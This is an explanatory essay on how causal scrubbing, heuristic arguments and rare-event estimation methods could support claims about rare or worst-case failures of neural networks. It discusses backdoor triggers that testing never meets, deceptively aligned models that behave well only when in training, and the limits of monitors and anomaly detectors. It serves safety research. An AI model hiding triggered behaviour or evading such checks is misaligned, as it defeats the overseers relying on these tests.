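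## Which standard could support a claim about rare or worst-case failures?

Claims about a model's failures come in three strengths. A developer might claim that the model does well on average on a dataset D, that it fails in a specified way with a given probability on a stated distribution D′, or that no input in a stated class S makes it fail. In the table, C(x) is 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't.

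| Claim | In symbols | Causal scrubbing | Heuristic arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average behaviour | E[f(x)] for x from D | Tests an explanation of it | Estimate it |
| Probability of a rare failure | P(C(x) = 1) for x from D′ | Covers only failures common enough to sample | Estimate it, subject to revision |
| No failing input | C(x) = 0 for every x in S | Doesn't address it | Can give it a probability |

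Neither standard can prove the claim in the last row, because a later argument could overturn any conclusion that either supports. The probability of a rare failure is also an average, but it has its own row because a probability of one in a billion is far harder to measure than an ordinary loss.

What we can infer about deployment from a failure probability under D′ depends on the choice of D′. If no input is more than r times as likely in deployment as under D′, the chance of failure in deployment is at most r times the chance under D′. If r is a million, a failure rate of one in a billion under D′ guarantees a rate of at most one in a thousand in deployment. An attacker can make r enormous by typing an input that D′ almost never produces.

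Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest making D′ wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in deployment. The suggestion is aimed at deceptively aligned models, which look for clues about whether they are still in training and behave well only if they are. If every possible deployment input had a probability of at least δ under D′, a proof that the failure probability was below δ would rule out failure on all of them. But δ would be extremely small. If D′ draws each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 48,262, the probability that a text starts with five particular tokens is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

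### A trigger that testing never meets

Suppose a network gives dangerous answers only when its input contains a trigger that occurs in one input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. If people then use the network ten billion times, the trigger will appear about ten times on average, and the chance that it never appears is about 0.005%.

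A test with no failures supports a weaker claim. After a million samples without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow about 30,000 failures over ten billion uses.

Causal scrubbing can also miss a trigger that never appears in the dataset. Suppose the network computes g(x) + t(x), where g is its ordinary behaviour and t(x) is 0 unless the trigger is present. To test the hypothesis that t doesn't matter, causal scrubbing replaces t(x) with its value on another input from the dataset. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, this replaces 0 with 0, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, just as it would if the network had no trigger.

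A dataset that contained the trigger at its natural frequency would hardly help. If the trigger appears in one input in a billion and raises the loss by 10 each time, it adds only 0.00000001 to the average loss. Letting f be 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 otherwise creates a different problem. When f depends only on the network's output, swapping that output for one from another input chosen at random leaves the average of f unchanged, so the hypothesis that nothing in the network matters passes whatever the failure rate is.

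Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can only test a hypothesis with the data provided. If just one input in the dataset contains the trigger, there is no other such input to swap it with, so the method can't test a hypothesis that correctly includes the trigger on that input. Once someone has found the trigger, researchers can build a dataset in which half of the inputs contain it and use causal scrubbing to test an explanation of how the network detects it.

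### Arguing about inputs that nobody has found

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. This can't fix a failure that the search doesn't find. Relaxed adversarial training doesn't require the adversary to produce an actual input. For example, an adversary might be unable to work out the password that unlocks a harmful behaviour, but could still point to the part of the network that checks for the password.

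A person or an automated method then has to judge whether the adversary is right, without an input to run the model on. In 2022, Redwood Research hoped that improved versions of causal scrubbing could make this judgment automatically.

The improvement would have to be substantial. In the network above, the argument would be about what happens when t(x) is not 0, and no input in the dataset produces that activation. Causal scrubbing takes all of its activations from inputs in the dataset, so it has no nonzero value to put in place of the 0. Redwood presented the idea as a possible application and hadn't demonstrated it.

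### Why heuristic arguments might reach further

The network's weights contain the mechanism that detects the trigger, even if no sampled input activates it. A heuristic argument is based on the weights, so it could in principle account for that mechanism. We could also use one to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², while for many circuits this could be done with a heuristic argument in exponentially less time.

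Their estimate of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, that some 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output all zeros shows how. It presumes independence three times:

1. Treat the inputs to each operation inside the function as independent. Essentially every intermediate value then comes out uniformly random, so each output bit is 0 half of the time.
2. Treat the 256 output bits as independent. A given input then produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.
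3. Treat the results for the 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs as independent. The chance that none of them produces all zeros is (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶) raised to the power 2²⁵⁶, which is about 1/e, or 37%.

If we count an output of all zeros as a failure, step 2 gives the probability of a rare failure, and step 3 assigns a 37% probability to the worst-case claim that no input fails.

For a function with the same 256-bit inputs but 300 output bits, the expected number of failing inputs would be 2²⁵⁶/2³⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁴. The same reasoning would put the chance that at least one input fails at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which would strongly support a worst-case claim but not prove it.

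Searching for a failing input would be hopeless in either case. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, where finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible but estimating that output's probability is easy.

However, SHA-256 is an unusually favourable case for the presumption of independence. Its designers tried to remove every usable relation between its parts, and cryptographers have spent years looking for any that remain. Training instead builds relations between a network's parts whenever they lower the loss, so the presumption is much riskier for a trained network.

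### How one missing correlation can ruin the estimate

Suppose the network's trigger detector fires only when thirty yes-or-no conditions all hold, and each holds on half of the inputs. If the conditions are independent, the detector fires with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Some corrections to this estimate are small. For example, by Christiano and colleagues' reasoning, an argument that two of the conditions almost always agree should roughly double it.

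A shared cause can produce a far larger error. Suppose that on 1% of inputs some feature, such as the text being in French, makes all thirty conditions hold. On the other 99%, the conditions are independent and each holds slightly less than half the time, so each still holds on exactly half of inputs overall. The detector now fires on 1% of inputs, about ten million times the estimated rate.

Checking the conditions in pairs would barely reveal the problem, because any two hold together on 25.25% of inputs, compared with 25% if they were independent. An estimate that included all 435 pairwise covariances and set the higher cumulants to zero would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, still more than 300,000 times too low.

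Ordinary testing would catch this mistake, since a thousand random inputs would include about ten failures. But if the shared cause were present in only one input in ten million, the failure would still be about a hundred times as common as the estimate implies, and a test on a million inputs would have a 90% chance of missing it. A developer who used both methods would probably still underestimate the failure rate.

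ARC's billiard example has the same structure. Presuming independence leaves out the case in which the balls stay in separate lanes. That case hardly affects the main estimate, but it eventually accounts for most of the remaining bias towards the left. Estimating a rare failure is like estimating that remaining bias, because a correlation that is negligible for the average can account for almost all of the rare failures.

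Christiano and colleagues also note that the same kind of estimate would be completely wrong about a physical system in which complex life develops. Proving the estimate accurate would therefore require proving that life is rare in that system. This helps explain why they don't expect proofs for most systems of interest, but it also shows how much a heuristic estimate can depend on unproven assumptions.

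### Rare outputs of trained language models

Wu and Hilton tested several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. The rare output was a particular token being the model's top prediction for the next token, which is harmless. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, random English words and Python tokens ending in a colon. In all eight, each token was independent of the others.

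To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to give useful estimates in this range.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Each sampled input that produces the rare output counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its original probability and q(x) is its new one. If the new distribution makes every such input 100,000 times as likely, and 10% of the samples produce the rare output, the estimated probability is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million.

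One version adjusts the probabilities at each position in the text separately, favouring tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other takes a guided random walk, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

A third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), can estimate how often a model outputs a target token without finding an input that produces it. QLD records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction chosen for the target token and one containing everything else. It makes the two parts uncorrelated and then presumes that they are independent. This lets it combine the first part of any activation with the second part of any other, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction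 of these that would make the model output the target token.

The last method was a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton gave each estimate a penalty of s − ln s − 1, where s is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4.

Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than the baseline. The baseline barely improved on giving the same estimate for every token. Adjusting each position separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random walk worked better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

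These results favour searching for failures over reasoning about them, at least for small models and artificial text. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure, so it would fail on a well-hidden trigger. That is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD, which they call an early proof of concept for estimates based on a presumption of independence. QLD is only partly deductive in ARC's sense, because it takes activations from sampled runs instead of deriving their distribution from the weights.

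The setting was also much simpler than those that worry safety researchers. A developer could easily filter out one forbidden token, whereas a dangerous plan might take thousands of tokens and involve actions in the outside world. Wu and Hilton suggest that a formal definition can still cover complicated behaviour. For instance, one could define "the model writes buggy code" as a second model reporting a bug in that code.

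### A second attempt at the same benchmark

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and distributions with a new estimation method and a new scoring method. An estimate of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object to this adjustment because in real use nobody would know the true probabilities, which are what the method is supposed to estimate.

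Parulekar and Liu's penalty stays finite at zero, so it needs no adjustment. It also has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

In the unadjusted estimates, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because the search had found no successful input. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to its presumption of independence. Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent, and language models have a few activations with extreme values that may link the two parts QLD treats as independent.

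Their own method, which adapts a technique called multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a probability of 1/10 give a combined probability of one in a billion. The program works like this:

1. Start with a population of activations and measure how close the target token is to winning in each.
2. Keep the closest ones, discard the rest, and record the fraction kept.
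3. Copy the survivors and make small random changes to the copies, so that they remain plausible activations and don't fall back below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the target token wins, then multiply the recorded fractions.

In step 3, "plausible" means likely under a distribution fitted to the model's real activations. This distribution treats an activation's coordinates as independent after they are rescaled to remove their correlations. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their method therefore also assumes independence, although its assumption is explicit and easier to replace. On hexadecimal text, the method produced some severe underestimates, which they trace to a poor fit in the tails of the distribution. This may be the shared-cause problem again, since a distribution with independent coordinates can't represent a tendency for several coordinates to become extreme together.

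When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, QLD did better because it usually overestimated.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks might prefer the method that overestimates. That makes sense if the method overestimates reliably. But QLD overestimates because it makes a false assumption about these particular models, and the same assumption could make it underestimate on another model.

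The evidence is also noisy for the rarest tokens. A probability of one in a billion yields only about four successes in 4.3 billion samples, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%. That error is still small compared with the spread of the estimates.

Parulekar and Liu describe other recent work that is closer to how people use language models. Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme value statistics to forecast, from a small evaluation, how often a rare behaviour will appear at deployment scale. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed question if someone asked it repeatedly. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then reweight the results as in importance sampling. Both approaches start from sampled answers, so neither is a heuristic argument in ARC's sense.

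### Training a model to have fewer rare failures

Estimates that use no samples have done well on rare events in networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues found that the advantage of their cumulant methods over sampling grew as the event became rarer. They suggest that training on such estimates could greatly reduce the probability of catastrophic failures. They haven't shown this for a trained language model, whose weights and inputs are much harder to analyze.

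Wu and Hilton explain that developers could use gradient descent to lower the estimated failure probability if the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the model is trained on the failing inputs that the search finds. Training on an estimate based on activations could reduce failures even when nobody can find the inputs that cause them.

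Training might lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. For example, the trigger detector's thirty conditions could be independent or could share a cause. An estimator that ignores the shared cause gives both versions the same figure, so training to lower that figure would not favor the safer version. Training could even raise the true probability if the easiest way to lower the estimate were to strengthen correlations that the estimator ignores. Developers would need an estimator that stays accurate as training changes the network.

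### Detecting a failure as it happens

All these methods require developers to define the failure and the distribution of inputs in advance. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead checks each input as it arrives. Developers first explain why the model behaves as it does on trusted data. In deployment, a program raises an alarm when the model produces a familiar output through a mechanism that the explanation doesn't cover.

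In the earlier camera example, suppose that on trusted data the model predicts a smiling face only when a smiling person will be in the room. If it later predicts a smiling face because of tampering, the program should raise an alarm, even if nobody had anticipated the tampering.

ARC proposes starting with a heuristic argument that explains the trusted predictions, then looking for a part of it that explains all of them but not the new one. Here that part would be the link between smiling people and smiling faces. This would require heuristic arguments that explain a trained network's behaviour, and an estimator that can attribute a prediction to particular parts of an argument.

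Causal scrubbing suggests a simpler test. Suppose that, in the network that computes g(x) + t(x), t is always 0 on trusted data. The hypothesis that t doesn't matter passes on that data, so scrubbing there doesn't reveal the trigger in advance. But when an input with the trigger arrives, even if the trigger is unknown, the program can replace t(x) with its value on a trusted input and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on something that played no part in the trusted behaviour.

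This test needs a good explanation of the network's ordinary behaviour. A detector based on the hypothesis that everything matters would never raise an alarm, while one based on an explanation that leaves out something the network normally uses would raise too many. Redwood's most detailed explanation of its parenthesis classifier preserved the right answer on only 82% of strings, so a detector based on it would raise a false alarm on about 18% of ordinary strings. If one input in a billion were a real anomaly, that detector would raise about 180 million false alarms for every real one.

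Even with an accurate explanation, harmless inputs could look anomalous because they are new. For example, a model might use some components only for French text. If the trusted data were all in English, the first French input would look anomalous. Developers could add French text to the trusted data, but then they would have to be sure that none of it contained the behaviour they wanted to detect.

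Redwood Research proposes a related use of explanations, which involves a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one. A program would search for explanations of why the two models take similar actions. The structure of those explanations might reveal whether the strong model was deceptively aligned, without anyone having to understand their content. This is an idea for future work, and it would need a much better way to find and check explanations than either standard now offers.

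Mechanistic anomaly detection still depends on a worst-case claim. A developer who relies on it needs to know that the detector will catch every serious failure on any possible input. The detector could miss a failure if the model caused harm through the same mechanism that it uses for ordinary requests, because there would be nothing unfamiliar to detect.

### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer who wanted to base one on an estimate of rare failures would need a formal definition of failure, a stated distribution of inputs, and a limit on how far real use could depart from that distribution. They would also need a reason to believe that no further argument would raise the estimate much. Years of failed attacks provide such a reason for SHA-256, but a newly trained model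 has no comparable record.

Causal scrubbing could provide evidence that an explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour is accurate on the tested data. This would help with rare failures only if they came from the same mechanisms as the ordinary behaviour. Scrubbing alone couldn't establish that they do, because a trigger that stays dormant on the tested data has no effect on the score.

The experiments on rare outputs fall well short of these requirements. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a source of diagnostic evidence, not a way to certify that a model is safe. Its estimates depend on the fitted distribution of activations, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any text a person could type. They recommend combining the estimates with tests on real inputs and a safety analysis of the specific deployment.
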